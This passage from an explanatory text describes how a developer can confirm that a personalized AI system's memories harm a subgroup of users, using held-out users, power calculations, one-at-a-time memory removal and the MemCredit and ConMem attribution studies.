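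The remedy is to test the group on users who were not included in the search. Before looking at any new results, the developer writes down the definition of the group, the harm, the comparison and the number of users. If the developer tests only one group, the ordinary 5% significance threshold applies. If the developer tests five, each needs a threshold of 1%.

The new data must come from users who were not in the search. Later conversations with the same users could confirm that those 23 people still have a problem, but not whether others like them do. The simplest method is to divide users at random before searching, search in one half, and keep the other half for the check. This leaves less data for the search, which is a problem when harms are rare. The alternative is to wait for new users to join, but the suspected harm continues in the meantime.

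The developer should plan the check for a smaller effect than the search suggested. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% takes about 2,300 group members on each side of the comparison, but detecting a rise to only 0.2% takes about 18,500. If the check is too small, it may miss a real harm, and the developer might wrongly conclude that the group is unaffected. When the suspected harm is severe, it makes sense to protect the group first, for example by switching it to the unpersonalized version, and run the check on a small part of it.

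### Removing one memory at a time

After confirming that a group is at risk, the developer can look for the cause by retesting a request that produced a harmful answer. This means restoring the user's memories as they were just before the request, removing one, and sending the request again. If the new answer is harmless, the missing memory was probably involved.

Finding the memory that causes harmful answers by removing one memory at a time requires many answers per memory. Suppose 30% of answers are harmful with the full set of memories, and the developer generates ten answers with each memory removed in turn. Removing an irrelevant memory leaves the rate at 30%, so there is a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) that all ten answers are harmless and the memory wrongly appears to be the cause. The ChatGPT users in Zannettou's study had 26 memories on average, and across 26 memories the chance of at least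 one such mistake is about 52%. With 20 answers per memory, or 520 in total, it drops to about 2%.

Testing only the memories that look related to the request saves effort but may miss harmful ones. *MemCredit* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replayed an AI agent's decisions in simulated household tasks with and without individual memories. In 86.9% of 1,041 comparisons, the memory made no measurable difference. How closely a memory matched the situation had almost no correlation with whether it helped (−0.011). The study measured task success rather than harm, but its results are consistent with the earlier case in which notes about hiking and camping weakened a refusal about melting metal.

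Removing memories one at a time can also miss the cause. Suppose one note says a user works in a pharmacy and another mentions a past overdose. The table shows two hypothetical patterns of harm.

| Notes the model reads | Harm rate if either note is enough | Harm rate if it takes both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 2% |
| Pharmacy job only | 30% | 2% |
| Overdose only | 30% | 2% |
| Both | 30% | 30% |

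If either note alone can cause the harm, removing just one changes nothing, and the developer might conclude that both are harmless. If the harm requires both notes, removing either one stops it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues deal with the first pattern by adding and removing each memory alongside many selections of the others. Shapley attribution, which they also discuss, averages a memory's effect over every order in which the memories could be added. In this example it gives each note 14 of the 28 percentage points in both patterns, so it identifies the notes but can't show whether deleting one would be enough. With two or three suspect memories, testing every combination is better. With 26 memories there are 67 million combinations, so the developer has to narrow the list first, for example by keeping only half the memories and checking whether the harm continues.

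A change in the answer may also have nothing to do with the memory, so *ConMem* (Zhang, Ji et al., 2026) uses two judges. The first compares the answers with and without a memory and isn't told which is which. The second sees the memory and decides whether the answer used it. The method counts a memory as harmful in a given test only if the first judge prefers the answer without it and the second finds that the memory caused the change.

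They also test each memory on three new requests: one where it should help, one where it shouldn't matter, and one where circumstances have changed. In their example, a user asks for a restaurant for a vegetarian colleague, and the system records that the user is vegetarian. Weeks later, it won't recommend a steakhouse for the user's own birthday. Tests like these could show a developer how far a bad memory's effects spread and what the user would lose if the system deleted it. But the tests aren't yet reliable enough to automate deletion. The method's choices about whether to keep a memory matched users' choices in 75.2% of 1,079 cases, compared with 72.2% for keeping every memory.

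If the harm continues after the developer has removed every memory and the profile, the cause is elsewhere, perhaps in the shared model or in weights trained on the user's data. If one memory caused the harm, it may define the harmed group better than the original search did. For example, a tree might have flagged users under 25 who chat at night, when the cause is a note the system wrote about their sleeping pills. The developer can then look for that kind of note in users of every age and repeat the check on fresh users with the new definition.
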